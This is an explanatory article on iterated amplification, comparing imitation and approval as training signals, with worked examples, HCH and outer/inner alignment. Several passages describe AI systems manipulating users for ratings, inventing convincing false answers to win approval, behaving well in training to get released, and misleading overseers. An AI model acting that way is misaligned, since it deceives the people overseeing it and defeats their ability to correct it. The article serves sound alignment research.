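# Imitation and approval as training signals in iterated amplification

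## What is iterated amplification, and why does its training signal matter?

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a method for training an AI model on tasks too hard for one person to perform or grade. A person works on a task with help from several copies of the current model. The next version of the model learns from what they produce together, and the cycle repeats with better copies. Paul Christiano, who developed the method, was working at OpenAI when the main paper on it came out in 2018. He meant it as a contribution to AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want.

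"Learns from" can mean two things. The new model can learn to give the same answers as the person and the copies, or to give answers that they would rate highly. For several years people discussed both under one name, although they lead to different systems that fail in different ways.

### Tasks that no one person can teach

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the model is doing, such as a correct label to match or a score to raise. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can work out who won a game of Go. A person can show a model how to label images or drive a car well, or judge its attempts. But no one person can demonstrate good economic policy, or take in enough of a large computer network to judge whether an AI system is defending it well.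 Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale". A person could still judge some of them by waiting, for example by looking at economic growth several years later, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive.

In practice, developers often fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what they want. User satisfaction, for instance, can stand in for long-term benefit to society. Problems arise when training optimises the proxy heavily. Christiano and colleagues warn that an agent which maximises reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

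Amplification replaces the proxy with the assumption that a person who cannot do a whole task can still split it into clear smaller parts and do the smallest parts alone. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of a person who must defend a collection of servers and routers, and who can divide the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Further splitting leads to tasks as small as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Whether interesting real tasks can be split this neatly is an empirical question, and Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments, in which a hand-written program did the splitting, provide no evidence on it.

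### One round of the loop

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives the notation that later discussion mostly follows. H is a human, M is the current model, and Amp(M) is H answering a question with access to M. Amp(M) is the amplified overseer. One round runs like this:

1. H receives a question, say how to defend the servers and routers.
2. H writes smaller questions and sends each one to a separate copy of M.
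3. H reads the replies and uses them to settle the original question. H and the copies together make up Amp(M).
4. Training adjusts M on the output of Amp(M), so that M learns to do in one quick pass what took H and many copies much longer. This step is distillation.

The next round uses the improved M. At the start, M answers at random, so its replies are useless to H, and Amp(M) is no better than H alone. M first learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. Once M gives those reliably, H can combine them into slightly harder answers, and M learns these too. Throughout training, Amp(M) stays modestly ahead of M, and M keeps learning to match it.

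In theory, the growth can be fast. Suppose H always consults two copies and each new model reproduces its overseer perfectly. After one round the model stands in for one human. After two rounds it stands in for three, because H consults two copies that each stand in for one human. After three it stands in for seven, and after ten for 1,023. Christiano and colleagues describe the result they hope for as an approximation of an exponentially large team of copies of H. The final model need not work like a team, though. Splitting questions only generates training data, and the model may reach the same answers in a quite different way.

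H does not have to take part in every question either. In their implementation, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict how H splits questions and combines replies, then used it to produce most of the training data. The second model's job is easier because it never has to solve a whole task.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved through a similar cycle. A slow search over possible moves beat the network's first guess, and the network then learned to predict what the search would find. The rules of Go determine who won, and that result kept training aimed at winning. Iterated amplification has no such outside check. The goal enters only through how H divides questions, combines replies and judges answers. If the training signal conveys H's judgement poorly, nothing else in the loop will correct the error, and the next overseer will contain copies of the flawed model.

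### Copying the overseer or earning its approval

The 2018 paper describes the model as learning from the amplified overseer, Amp(M), just as it would traditionally learn from H alone. Like a person, Amp(M) can teach by demonstration or by judgement. Christiano and colleagues trained their model to predict Amp(M)'s answers, but in many important applications they expected to learn a reward function from the overseer and train the model to maximise it.

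Hubinger treats imitative amplification and approval-based amplification as separate proposals. In the first, M learns to give the answer that Amp(M) would give. In the second, M learns to give answers that Amp(M) rates highly.

Suppose the task is to name the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. Under imitation, the amplified overseer reads the copies' replies and writes an answer that names two risks, and training moves M towards that answer. Under approval, M writes an answer first, and the amplified overseer consults the copies and grades it. If M finds a third risk that the overseer would not have thought of but would recognise when shown it, imitation pushes M to leave it out, while approval rewards M for including it. But approval may also reward M for inventing a risk that merely sounds convincing.

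### Three ways of learning, and a measure of distance

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, is supervised learning on recorded pairs of situation and response. For example, an engineer records an operator steering a robot arm, pairs each camera image with the operator's movement, and trains a network to predict the movement from the image. In amplification, the pairs consist of questions and the amplified overseer's answers.

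Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of correct answers. A chess program, for example, plays many games and receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training makes it more likely to play the moves that led to wins, without anyone having to show it a good move. When approval is the training signal, the overseer's rating replaces the win-or-loss score.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. If a driver slows down near schools even when late, a learner might infer that the driver values children's safety above speed, and then plan its own routes accordingly. This method uses the same evidence as cloning but produces a reward to maximise, which is one reason the word "imitation" has caused confusion. Christiano and colleagues doubt that it can handle tasks beyond human scale. It would need an accurate model of human thinking to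 distinguish what people want from what they merely fail to achieve, and people's true preferences can't be observed directly. For example, a beginner who loses at chess may be playing badly or may want to lose, and a learner can't tell which from the moves alone.

For imitation one also needs a measure of how far the model is from the overseer. The usual one is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions. Write p(x) for the probability that the overseer gives answer x, and q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. Then

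KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) ).

It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q gives KL(q‖p), which is generally a different number. Take an overseer who, asked how to deal with a compromised server, recommends a patch or a restart about equally often and almost never recommends wiping the disk. Compare two imperfect models of that overseer, using natural logarithms:

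| | Patch | Restart | Wipe disk | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer (p) | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Narrow model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spread-out model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

KL(p‖q) averages over the overseer's answers, so it is large when the model hardly ever gives an answer that the overseer often gives. By this measure the spread-out model is a much better copy than the narrow one, although it recommends wiping the disk a third of the time. KL(q‖p) averages over the model's own answers, so it is large when the model often gives answers that the overseer would almost never give. By this measure the narrow model is the better copy. Behavioural cloning minimises KL(p‖q). Minimising KL(q‖p) means drawing answers from the model and scoring each by how likely the overseer was to give it, which looks much like reinforcement learning. The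 choice between the two matters a lot unless the model can match the overseer exactly, in which case both are zero.

### The ideal case: HCH

The ideal end point of imitative amplification is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which Christiano defined and named in January 2016. He imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a perfect copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. To examine the network, the first Hugh would ask a second about the servers, the second would ask others about single machines, and so on until some Hugh far down the tree had only one log line to read.

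HCH is relevant to training because it is a fixed point of Amp. If M already answers every question as Amp(M) would, then imitating Amp(M) changes nothing. Repeatedly replacing M with "H consulting M" produces the tree of humans. Hubinger notes that imitative amplification reaches this limit only with a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is therefore a standard to compare real systems with. Christiano called HCH his best way of precisely specifying a human's "enlightened judgment" but conceded that it had plenty of problems. Whether such a tree would be safe remains in dispute.

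The limit of approval-based amplification is an approval tree, in which humans alternate with models that maximise those humans' approval. This tree is not in general the same as HCH.

### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates two problems, and asking what perfect training would produce addresses only the first. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended. For example, a model that faithfully pursued the satisfaction ratings above could still cheat its users. Inner alignment concerns the gap between the training objective and the objective that the trained model pursues.

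Their example of an inner failure is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward, so the reward does not distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may skillfully navigate to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues defined the problem for models that run an internal search for outputs that score well on some objective. Hubinger later broadened it to the question of how training can guarantee a model that is trying to do what it was trained for.

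In amplification, the training signal determines the outer question, which is whether we would like a model that really tried to match HCH (under imitation) or to win the amplified overseer's approval (under approval). The inner question arises with either signal, since a model can copy its overseer on every training question and still behave differently on a new one. Hubinger thinks the signal may matter here too, because a model that gains from fooling H might become harder to inspect. But he also allows that approval might produce more helpful copies of M, and so an overseer that is better at inspection.

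### How the two ideas became entangled

Approval came first, in December 2014, when Christiano described an approval-directed agent. It estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent that pursues its own goal may work against its users and hide the fact if that goal is specified slightly wrongly, whereas an approval-directed agent with a bored, careless overseer would, he argued, just do sloppy work. The drawback is that an approval-directed agent acts well only where both it and its overseer can see what is good.

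That makes a smart overseer valuable, and later the same month Christiano proposed getting one by letting the overseer consult the agent while rating its actions. This is the amplification loop with approval as its signal. In 2016 he defined HCH in terms of perfect imitation, along with a variant in which a reinforcement learner maximises the evaluation of a human who can consult that same learner. A 2017 outline described training each new agent on a learned reward function, and the 2018 experiments used supervised prediction. In *Iterated Amplification*, a curated series of posts, Christiano presents the method as a general outline that can use arbitrary algorithms for reward learning and amplification. If the training signal is one replaceable part among several, writers have little reason to keep specifying which one they mean.

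Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on this work, wrote that for a long time he had not understood how approval-directed agents fitted into amplification, because people had switched to talking about imitation or used the two terms interchangeably. In his reconstruction, Christiano began with approval-directed agents as an alternative to goal-directed ones, used amplification to scale them up, came to regard approval as a form of imitation learning, and finally extended the method to other kinds of machine learning, including more goal-directed ones. This is an informed guess, not Christiano's own history, and Dai asked others to correct him if he was wrong. The dates support the early steps but fit a clean switch from approval to imitation less well, since the 2017 outline still included reward-based training and Christiano later named maximising the overseer's approval as his preferred approach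 to distillation. He preferred it partly because he worried about what happens when the overseer becomes too capable for the model to imitate.

The researcher Rohin Shah told Dai that approval-direction was very similar to imitation, because it could be seen as imitating an odd human who thinks for a while before every action. Dai thought approval looked a lot riskier, because the system searches for whatever scores best on an estimate of human approval. Another reader, commenting on a summary of the method, considered the imitative design safe and the reward-based one unsafe, and asked for the two to have separate names.

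The essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* separates the intuition that one could build approval-directed agents from the algorithms of iterated distillation and amplification, and treats each as a foundation of Christiano's programme in the 2010s.

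## How does each version train the model?

The two versions of iterated amplification differ in distillation, the step in which M learns from the amplified overseer. M can learn to copy the overseer's answers through supervised learning, but it needs reinforcement learning to learn from the overseer's judgements.

### Learning from the overseer's answers

One step of imitative training runs like this:

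1. Draw a question, Y.
2. Have Amp(M) answer it, and record the answer, X.
3. Adjust M so that it becomes more likely to give X when it receives Y.

Rohin Shah gave essentially this recipe in a comment on *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, a 2019 post by William Saunders, posting as William_S.

The last step needs a measure of error. Write q(X) for the probability that M gives answer X when it receives Y. The usual penalty for one recorded pair is −log q(X). With natural logarithms, the penalty is zero if M is certain to give X, 0.69 if M gives it half the time, and 4.6 if M gives it one time in a hundred. The overseer gives each possible answer x with probability p(x), so the average penalty, known as the cross-entropy, is

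L = −Σₓ p(x) · log q(x) = KL(p‖q) − Σₓ p(x) · log p(x).

The last term, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the overseer's answers, which measures how unpredictable they are. M can't change it in this step, so lowering L lowers KL(p‖q) by the same amount. Training doesn't require knowing p, because the recorded answers are samples from it.

M writes an answer one word at a time, choosing each word from a probability distribution that depends on the question and the words so far. The logarithm of q(X) is therefore a sum with one term per word:

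log q(X) = Σₜ log q(wₜ | Y, w₁ … wₜ₋₁).

A recorded answer of twenty words gives M twenty small prediction problems, each with a known solution.

In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained M at the same time as the predictor that stood in for H. The predictor learned from stored transcripts of every subquestion, reply and final answer. It had to keep learning because M's replies kept changing.

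M's target also changes during training, since the overseer contains copies of M. Each training step treats the recorded answer as fixed. Christiano and colleagues slowed this change by letting the overseer consult an average of M's recent versions instead of the newest one, which seemed to make training more stable in early tests.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions have to include both the questions people care about and the subquestions that come up in answering them. If M hasn't been trained to judge log lines, H gets little from asking it about one.

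### Learning from the overseer's judgement

Approval-based training reverses the order of writing and consulting:

1. Draw a question, Y.
2. Sample an answer, X, from M.
3. Ask Amp(M), "How good is X as an answer to Y?" H consults copies of M and returns a score, r(X).
4. Adjust M in proportion to r(X) · ∇ log q(X).

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in M's internal settings that most quickly raises the log-probability of the answer M has just given. William_S wrote the update in this form, which is the policy-gradient method REINFORCE.

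The formula follows from the aim of raising the average score, Σₓ q(x) · r(x). Its gradient is Σₓ r(x) · ∇q(x). Since ∇q(x) equals q(x) · ∇ log q(x), the gradient is also

Σₓ q(x) · r(x) · ∇ log q(x),

which is an average over M's own answers. An average can be estimated from samples, so the overseer has to score only the answers that M happens to give. Nor does anyone need to calculate how H's opinion would shift if a word in the answer changed slightly. As Shah explained to Wei Dai, who had asked about the formula, this is the standard method for rewards that one cannot differentiate through.

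If scores run from 0 to 10, the raw formula makes even a sampled answer that scored 3 more likely. Good answers still gain in the long run, because higher scores produce larger increases and the probabilities must add up to one, but learning this way is noisy. Programmers therefore usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the score M normally earns. With a baseline of 7, a score of 3 counts as −4 and makes the answer less likely. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update.

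Imitation can reuse its data. Christiano and colleagues trained on each pair about ten times before discarding it. The policy gradient averages over the answers M currently gives, so old samples soon stop representing them. *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (2024), a paper on training language models, notes that policy-gradient methods need samples from the current model or one close to it, and that generating them takes a lot of compute.

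Scores from an amplified overseer take even more work to produce, since each one requires a person's time and many calls to M. Developers can reduce this work by training a reward model on a limited number of the overseer's judgements and using it to score the remaining samples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to make language models follow people's preferences, does this with ordinary human judges. In amplification, the reward model would predict the overseer's judgements, much as the predictor of H predicted H's answers.

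### A worked example with four answers

Suppose the question is why a company's web server stopped responding last night, and M can give only four answers:

- A: The disk filled up with log files.
- B: The disk filled up with log files because the nightly clean-up had stopped running.
- C: There was a power cut.
- D: An intruder shut the server down, followed by a detailed and convincing timeline.

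Answers A and B are true, and B is more complete. C is a careless guess. D is false, but the overseer finds it persuasive. An overseer who has to write an answer usually writes A, while one who rates them puts D above B and B above A.

Suppose M stores one number for each of the four answers and converts these numbers into probabilities, so that raising a number makes its answer more likely. At first, M gives each answer a quarter of the time. The average imitation update to each number is p − q, the overseer's probability of giving that answer minus M's. The average approval update is q · (r − r̄), where r is the answer's rating and r̄ is M's average rating, which starts at 6.75.

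| Answer | Overseer writes it | Overseer's rating | First imitation update | First approval update | Perfect imitation | Perfect approval-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 7 | +0.35 | +0.06 | 60% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 8 | +0.05 | +0.31 | 30% | 0% |
| C | 9.9% | 3 | −0.15 | −0.94 | 9.9% | 0% |
| D | 0.1% | 9 | −0.25 | +0.56 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Average rating | | | | | 6.9 | 9 |

The first imitation update makes D less likely, while the first approval update raises D's probability more than any other answer's. After training, the perfect imitator gives D one time in a thousand, as the overseer does, and the perfect approval-seeker always gives D. If D were not on the list, the approval-seeker would always give B, which is better than what the overseer usually writes, while the imitator would still blame a power cut about one time in ten.

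M's starting point also affects what happens before training reaches these limits. Suppose M already copies the overseer when approval training begins, and produces D once in a thousand attempts. The first updates mostly favour B, and D becomes less likely at first even though it has the highest rating. With unlimited training on exact averages, M still ends up choosing D, but a real run that stops early may settle on B. William_S says M may learn faster by imitation when good human data are available, because it doesn't have to find good answers by trial. He expects the policy gradient to do better when the human examples are poor or hard to reproduce exactly.

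The overseer's entropy in this example is 0.90. An M that gives all four answers equally often has a cross-entropy of 1.39, and training can remove only the 0.48 that is KL divergence. Approval has no comparable term. If an overseer varies between A and B, an imitator learns to vary in the same way, but an approval-seeker learns to stop giving whichever answer earns the lower rating.

### Comparing two answers

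People find it hard to give absolute ratings and easier to say that B is better than A. Whether A deserves a 6 or a 7 depends on what else M could have said, and a rater's standards may drift over an afternoon.

In the comments on *AI Safety via Debate*, a post by ESRogs (2018), Christiano described a version of amplification based on choices between two answers. He called it the default setup for amplification with reinforcement learning. M samples two answers to the same question, and H asks M subquestions before picking the better one. M is trained to give the answers that H is most likely to pick.

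M's answers to the subquestions are judged the same way. If H asks whether the logs show a full disk, M should give the reply that would win if that subquestion were the original question. M gets no reward for a reply that helps A beat B. In debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue for rival answers before a human judge, each system would slant its reply to support its own side. Christiano saw this as the main difference between the methods. He also saw an advantage for debate, because a debater can direct the judge to an error deep in the subquestions, whereas amplification may never train on the subquestion that contains it.

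The idea of learning from comparisons came from work on simpler tasks. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people without special expertise compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. The agents learned Atari games and simulated movement without access to the true score, although people gave feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. A common way to turn such choices into a reward model is to assume that the probability of preferring X₁ to X₂ is

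e^r(X₁) / ( e^r(X₁) + e^r(X₂) ),

and to fit r to the recorded choices. Equal rewards then mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. After that, training can use the policy gradient as before.

Comparisons do not protect the overseer from D. Suppose H always picks the answer it would have rated higher, and M's answers compete against answers from a copy of the overseer. Counting a tie as half a win, C wins 5% of its contests, A 40%, B 85% and D nearly all of them. D was rated only one point out of ten higher than B, but a choice between two answers does not record the size of that difference.

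H may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no answer is best. Training then resembles a game in which M plays both sides, and if training converges, M ends up choosing randomly among the three answers, as a player does in rock-paper-scissors.

### Why a one-step problem needs reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually deals with long sequences of actions. If a chess program loses on move 40, training has to determine whether the mistake came on move 12 or move 39, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. An amplified overseer, however, scores each answer immediately and on its own. In a comment on William_S's post, Shah asked why anyone would want reinforcement learning here, since the credit assignment problem it exists to solve does not arise.

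Christiano replied that the algorithm still needs REINFORCE and a baseline, because M has to output its words one at a time. He added that one could instead call the problem "contextual bandits". In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward, and the action doesn't affect the next situation. A website choosing which headline to show each visitor faces this kind of task. The name would fit exactly if M could pick a whole answer in a single move from a short list, as in the example above.

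In practice, an overseer cannot score every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ answers of twenty words. Shah therefore offered a second framing, in which the state is the question plus the unfinished answer and each action adds a word. Every action earns zero reward except the last, which earns the overseer's score for the whole answer. This makes credit assignment a problem again, within a single answer.

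The four answers show what the baseline contributes. Suppose M copies the overseer, so its expected rating is 6.9 before it writes anything. Once it has written "The disk filled up with log files", only A and B remain possible, and the expected rating rises to 7.3. If M stops there, it gets a 7, which is 0.3 below expectation, so training makes stopping less likely. If M goes on to explain why the disk filled up, it gets an 8, which is 0.7 above expectation, so training makes continuing more likely. M therefore gets a separate training signal for the decision to continue, even though H rated only complete answers. Imitation doesn't need a baseline, because the recorded answer already contains the right word at each point.

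Christiano and Shah also found that they had been using "imitation learning" differently. Shah had used it both for the general aim of reproducing someone's behaviour and for behavioural cloning in particular. Christiano normally had in mind inverse reinforcement learning followed by training on the inferred reward, or methods that train a second network to tell the expert's output from the model's and reward the model for passing as the expert. In both cases the model learns from rewards, but it is rewarded for resembling the overseer. So the use of reinforcement learning does not show which version of amplification someone has in mind, because the versions differ in whether M is rewarded for matching the overseer or for getting its approval.

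Christiano also mentioned a case in which H talks with an assistant while evaluating an answer, instead of sending it separate questions. An early remark by the assistant can then change what H asks next, so the problem becomes a full reinforcement learning problem.

### Writing an answer or judging one

H writes answers in the imitation version and judges them in the approval version, so H may ask different subquestions. To write an explanation of the server failure, H might ask which service stopped first and what the last log entries contain. To judge answer B, H can ask whether the disk was full and when the clean-up last ran. When judging, H has a definite claim to check, but must also notice what the answer leaves out and where it misleads.

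Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which human participants at first broke a task into easier tasks, delegated those and used the results to complete it. For example, when asked for all the nouns in a sentence, they had to return a list. From March 2019, they broke down the evaluation of answers instead. For example, they had to choose whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to the request for nouns.

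Judging looks far easier than writing for some tasks. In the discussion of debate, Wei Dai gave the example of codebreaking. He thought that to train M by imitation, the overseer would have to know how to split the task into parts, which seemed to require an expert, whereas an overseer who judges only has to recognise a successful attack. Christiano disagreed that imitation needs an expert, because the overseer could have copies of M propose several solutions and keep the best, although he thought this would be dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning. William_S claims more generally that, with unlimited computation, the two versions converge on the same answer if the imitated human is allowed to search through all the possibilities.

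Hubinger reasons that if evaluating behaviour is easier than producing it, human approval should carry more information than an automatic measure of distance from a recorded answer, so M should learn more efficiently from approval. But he isn't certain, because a powerful language model could compute a distance that reflects meaning as well as wording. M could then learn from that distance by ordinary gradients, without the noise of sampling.

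The versions also differ in what H reads. Under imitation, H reads only M's replies to the subquestions, which M has learned to write as the overseer would. Under approval, H also reads M's attempt at Y, and both the attempt and the replies come from a model that has learned which answers H prefers.

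## What would each version produce if training succeeded perfectly?

In January 2020, Hubinger argued that if M were trained until it could not improve any further, imitation would produce HCH, a tree of humans whose parts people can reason about, but that nobody knows what a perfect approval-seeker would be like. Christiano and Ought had by then moved from imitation towards approval. Hubinger wanted researchers to find out whether imitative amplification works and is safe before giving up on it.

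### Judging a loss by its perfect models

A loss function is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. A trained model's safety also depends on its architecture and on how training goes, but Hubinger argues for judging the loss in isolation because objectives tend to outlast the methods people use to meet them. Researchers kept getting better at training models to classify images, for example, but soon replaced the plain networks they had started with. A safe loss could likewise stay useful as methods change.

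He thought it nearly impossible to write a loss that matches human goals exactly, so he proposed a weaker standard. Let 𝓜 be the set of all functions from inputs to outputs, let L(M) be the loss of a model M, and let ℓ* be the lowest loss that any model in 𝓜 achieves. Then L is outer aligned at optimum if

for every M in 𝓜, L(M) = ℓ* implies that M is trying to do what we want.

A loss fails the test if even one bad model can get a perfect score. Suppose a loss gives no penalty to a report on the server failure as long as the report mentions the disk. An honest report that mentions the disk scores perfectly, but so does one that mentions the disk and conceals a break-in.

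The word "trying" leaves room for honest mistakes. When a reader asked why it was there, Hubinger replied that HCH would make mistakes and that he still wanted to count it as aligned. If each of 1,023 humans in a tree has a one-in-a-hundred chance of misreading something, the tree will contain about ten misreadings, even though nobody in it is trying to give a wrong answer.

No real training run reaches ℓ*. Hubinger cares about the optimum because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises it hard. A loss that works for today's models may fail when training gets stronger, and he expects a loss that is aligned at optimum to degrade less. He goes through four ways in which a measure can come apart from a goal:

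| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example | If the loss is aligned at optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal | Measure and goal agree in ordinary cases but part at the extremes | Fuller explanations are usually better, but a thousand-page one is useless | Almost impossible |
| Causal | Measure and goal go together, but raising the measure does not advance the goal | Well-run servers raise few alarms, but switching off the alarms does not improve a server | Almost impossible |
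| Regressional | Picking high scorers also picks lucky errors in the measure | The top-rated answer of a thousand owes something to a generous rater | Absent at the optimum, possible before it |
| Adversarial | An agent with other aims exploits the measure | A model behaves well in training so that its developers will release it | Absent at the optimum, possible before it |

The last two rows leave a large gap. Suppose M copies its overseer on all but one in a million questions, and each exception adds 20 to the loss. The average loss rises by only 0.00002, which an engineer would hardly notice, even if M does something disastrous on the exceptions. Hubinger accepts that a deceptive model could appear before training reaches the optimum.

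### Imitation ends in a tree of humans

Write H[M] for H answering a question with help from M, and let M₀ be the untrained model. If every distillation step is perfect, then

M₁ = H[M₀], M₂ = H[H[M₀]], M₃ = H[H[H[M₀]]],

and so on. M₀ sits at the very bottom, and its random replies do no harm once there are enough layers above it for H to split the question into parts that people can answer alone. From then on, further rounds leave the answer to that question unchanged, and it is the answer HCH would give. More rounds bring harder questions within reach.

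Under imitation, a model with a perfect score satisfies M = Amp(M) on every question. HCH is one such fixed point of Amp, but there may be others. If H passes each question on unchanged and repeats whatever answer comes back, every possible M satisfies the equation, however wrong its answers are. So the claim that imitation ends in HCH assumes that H makes some progress each time H splits a question.

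It also assumes that training covers every question. Since 𝓜 contains all functions, it includes models that match Amp(M) on a finite training set and behave arbitrarily on other questions. Hubinger treats the gaps in any real dataset as a problem for inner alignment. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (November 2020), he added this assumption to his definition of outer alignment, which now referred to models that perform optimally "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data".

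A nearly perfect copy of one human may not give a nearly perfect copy of the tree. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) introduces an imitator that asks its human demonstrator for help whenever plausible models of that person disagree. This limits how much more likely an unlikely event can become when the imitator replaces the human. A commenter, probably Christiano judging by the ideas he calls his own, asked how the method would scale to HCH. If copying one human can make a catastrophe up to 1 + ε times as likely, copying N humans could make it up to (1 + ε)ᴺ times as likely, which is about 26,000 for 1,023 humans and an ε of 0.01. He thought ε may have to fall to about 1/N, which keeps the factor below 3, but he expected the number of questions for real humans to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε.

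Hubinger is confident in the tree because it contains only humans, and developers can influence what those humans do. He therefore hopes to ensure that all the optimisation comes from human thinking, and not, for example, from memetic selection, in which ideas spread through the tree because people tend to repeat them. In the 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, he added that people have solved many coordination problems before, and that developers could leave the question of what is good to the tree instead of working it out in advance.

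### Approval ends in a tree of humans and approval-seekers

Write r(X; Y, M) for the score that H gives to answer X to question Y after consulting M. If every round of approval training is perfect, then

Mₙ₊₁(Y) = the X that maximises r(X; Y, Mₙ).

Unrolling this over time gives a different tree. M₃ gives the answer that H rates highest after consulting M₂. M₂ gives the answers that H rated highest after consulting M₁, and M₁ gives those that H rated highest after consulting M₀. The tree alternates between humans and models trained for approval, with the newest model at the top and the oldest at the bottom.

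It is easy to mistake this limit for the answer that HCH would approve of most. A system that gave that answer would have one approval-seeker at the top and only humans below it. Suppose H has to choose between two explanations of the server failure, B (the disk filled up because the nightly clean-up had stopped) and D (an intruder shut the server down). H asks whether the logs show an unfamiliar login, and rates the explanations according to the reply:

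| | H's rating if the reply is "no" | H's rating if the reply is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| B: the clean-up stopped | 8 | 4 |
| D: an intruder | 2 | 9 |

The logs show no such login. If H consults HCH, another human reads the logs and says no, so B wins. In the approval tree, the reply comes from a model that has learned to give whatever answer a further H would rate highest. That will often be the truth. But if the model can write a "yes", with a time and an address, that the further H would rate above a plain "no", then H believes it and the approval tree gives D, an answer HCH would have rejected.

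Both trees therefore give B unless a false reply can beat a true one somewhere below H, in which case the approval tree gives D and HCH still gives B. Hubinger thinks people's approval is very easy to game (the evidence comes later), but he does not show that the approval tree must go wrong. He objects that a guarantee would have to cover arbitrary models at every level, each pleasing a different human with a different set of helpers. He objects similarly to debate with a human judge, because knowing where perfect play leads would require knowing whether some false claims are so persuasive that no counterargument can overcome them.

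Imitation also has a mathematical advantage under this definition. On any one question, KL divergence has a single minimum, the overseer's own distribution of answers, while approval can have many maxima. Suppose H gives full marks to B and also to a version of B that leaves out a second fault H never asks about. A model that gives either answer then has a perfect score. The definition requires both models to be trying to do what we want, so each blind spot in H's judgement adds more models for which someone would have to show this.

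### Can any loss pass the test?

A commenter called Ofer argued that no loss that depends only on outputs can pass. For any model with a perfect score, there could be a second one that first hacks its operating system, or carries out "mind crimes" (harm to minds it simulates), and then gives the same answers. Both models would have the same loss, so the loss fails. Ofer later acknowledged that the argument might not apply to a loss that also depends on something besides the output.

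Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which the model can affect the world as part of its output. An attack on the operating system then changes the output, so a loss that compares all channels with what the overseer would have done can penalise it. This does not help with mind crimes, since two models with identical outputs are the same function. It also idealises training, which in practice compares text. The objection applies equally to imitation and approval, so it weakens the definition without changing Hubinger's ranking of them.

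A different objection concerns imitation in particular. An ideal predictor would consider every computer program that fits the data and give more weight to simpler ones. Christiano has argued that some of these programs would contain simulated agents who predict correctly until they have something to gain by misleading us. Partly for this reason, Hubinger suspects that some systems built purely to predict data are not outer aligned. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* points out that the same worry should apply to imitative amplification, because imitating a person means predicting what that person would do and then doing it.

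The essay avoids this problem by taking "optimal" literally. A program that misleads must predict worse on at least one question, so it does not have the lowest loss on all of them. Perfect imitation therefore passes the test, and the simulated agents become an inner alignment problem. Hubinger's argument still holds, but it is less reassuring in practice, because it is hard to tell a perfect model from one that predicts perfectly only until deployment.

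Defining optimal performance also requires a correct answer to questions that no human was asked. For data that humans label, *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* suggests using the answer the labeller would have given. In imitative amplification, that would be the answer Amp(M) would have written. A missing approval rating could be defined in the same way.

Alex Turner, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), objects to searching for a loss that captures what we want. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises the strategy he rejects as writing such a loss to a very high standard, training on it, and getting the AI to care about nothing else. He thinks each step involves either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. HCH avoids part of the difficulty of writing the loss, because developers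 specify what they want only by choosing and instructing H. Hubinger's plan would still need a model that holds to one fixed standard, closeness to HCH, even on questions far from its training.

### Is a tree of humans safe?

Hubinger's case for HCH depends on instructing the humans "not to do things like instantiate arbitrary Turing machines", meaning they should not carry out the steps of whatever program they are given. If they followed the steps without understanding them, the result would depend on the program rather than on their judgement.

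Wei Dai doubted that the humans could follow this instruction and still do complex tasks. Some versions of amplification use low-bandwidth oversight, in which each human sees only a small amount of information. This is a security measure, because a misleading argument or blackmail threat might corrupt one human and spread to others, and short messages leave less room for such attacks. But people who see only a few words at a time may be unable to do anything complicated except by following rules blindly. Hubinger agreed that low-bandwidth oversight probably could not do much, and thought each human would have to see more. That would expose them to the attacks the restriction was meant to prevent.

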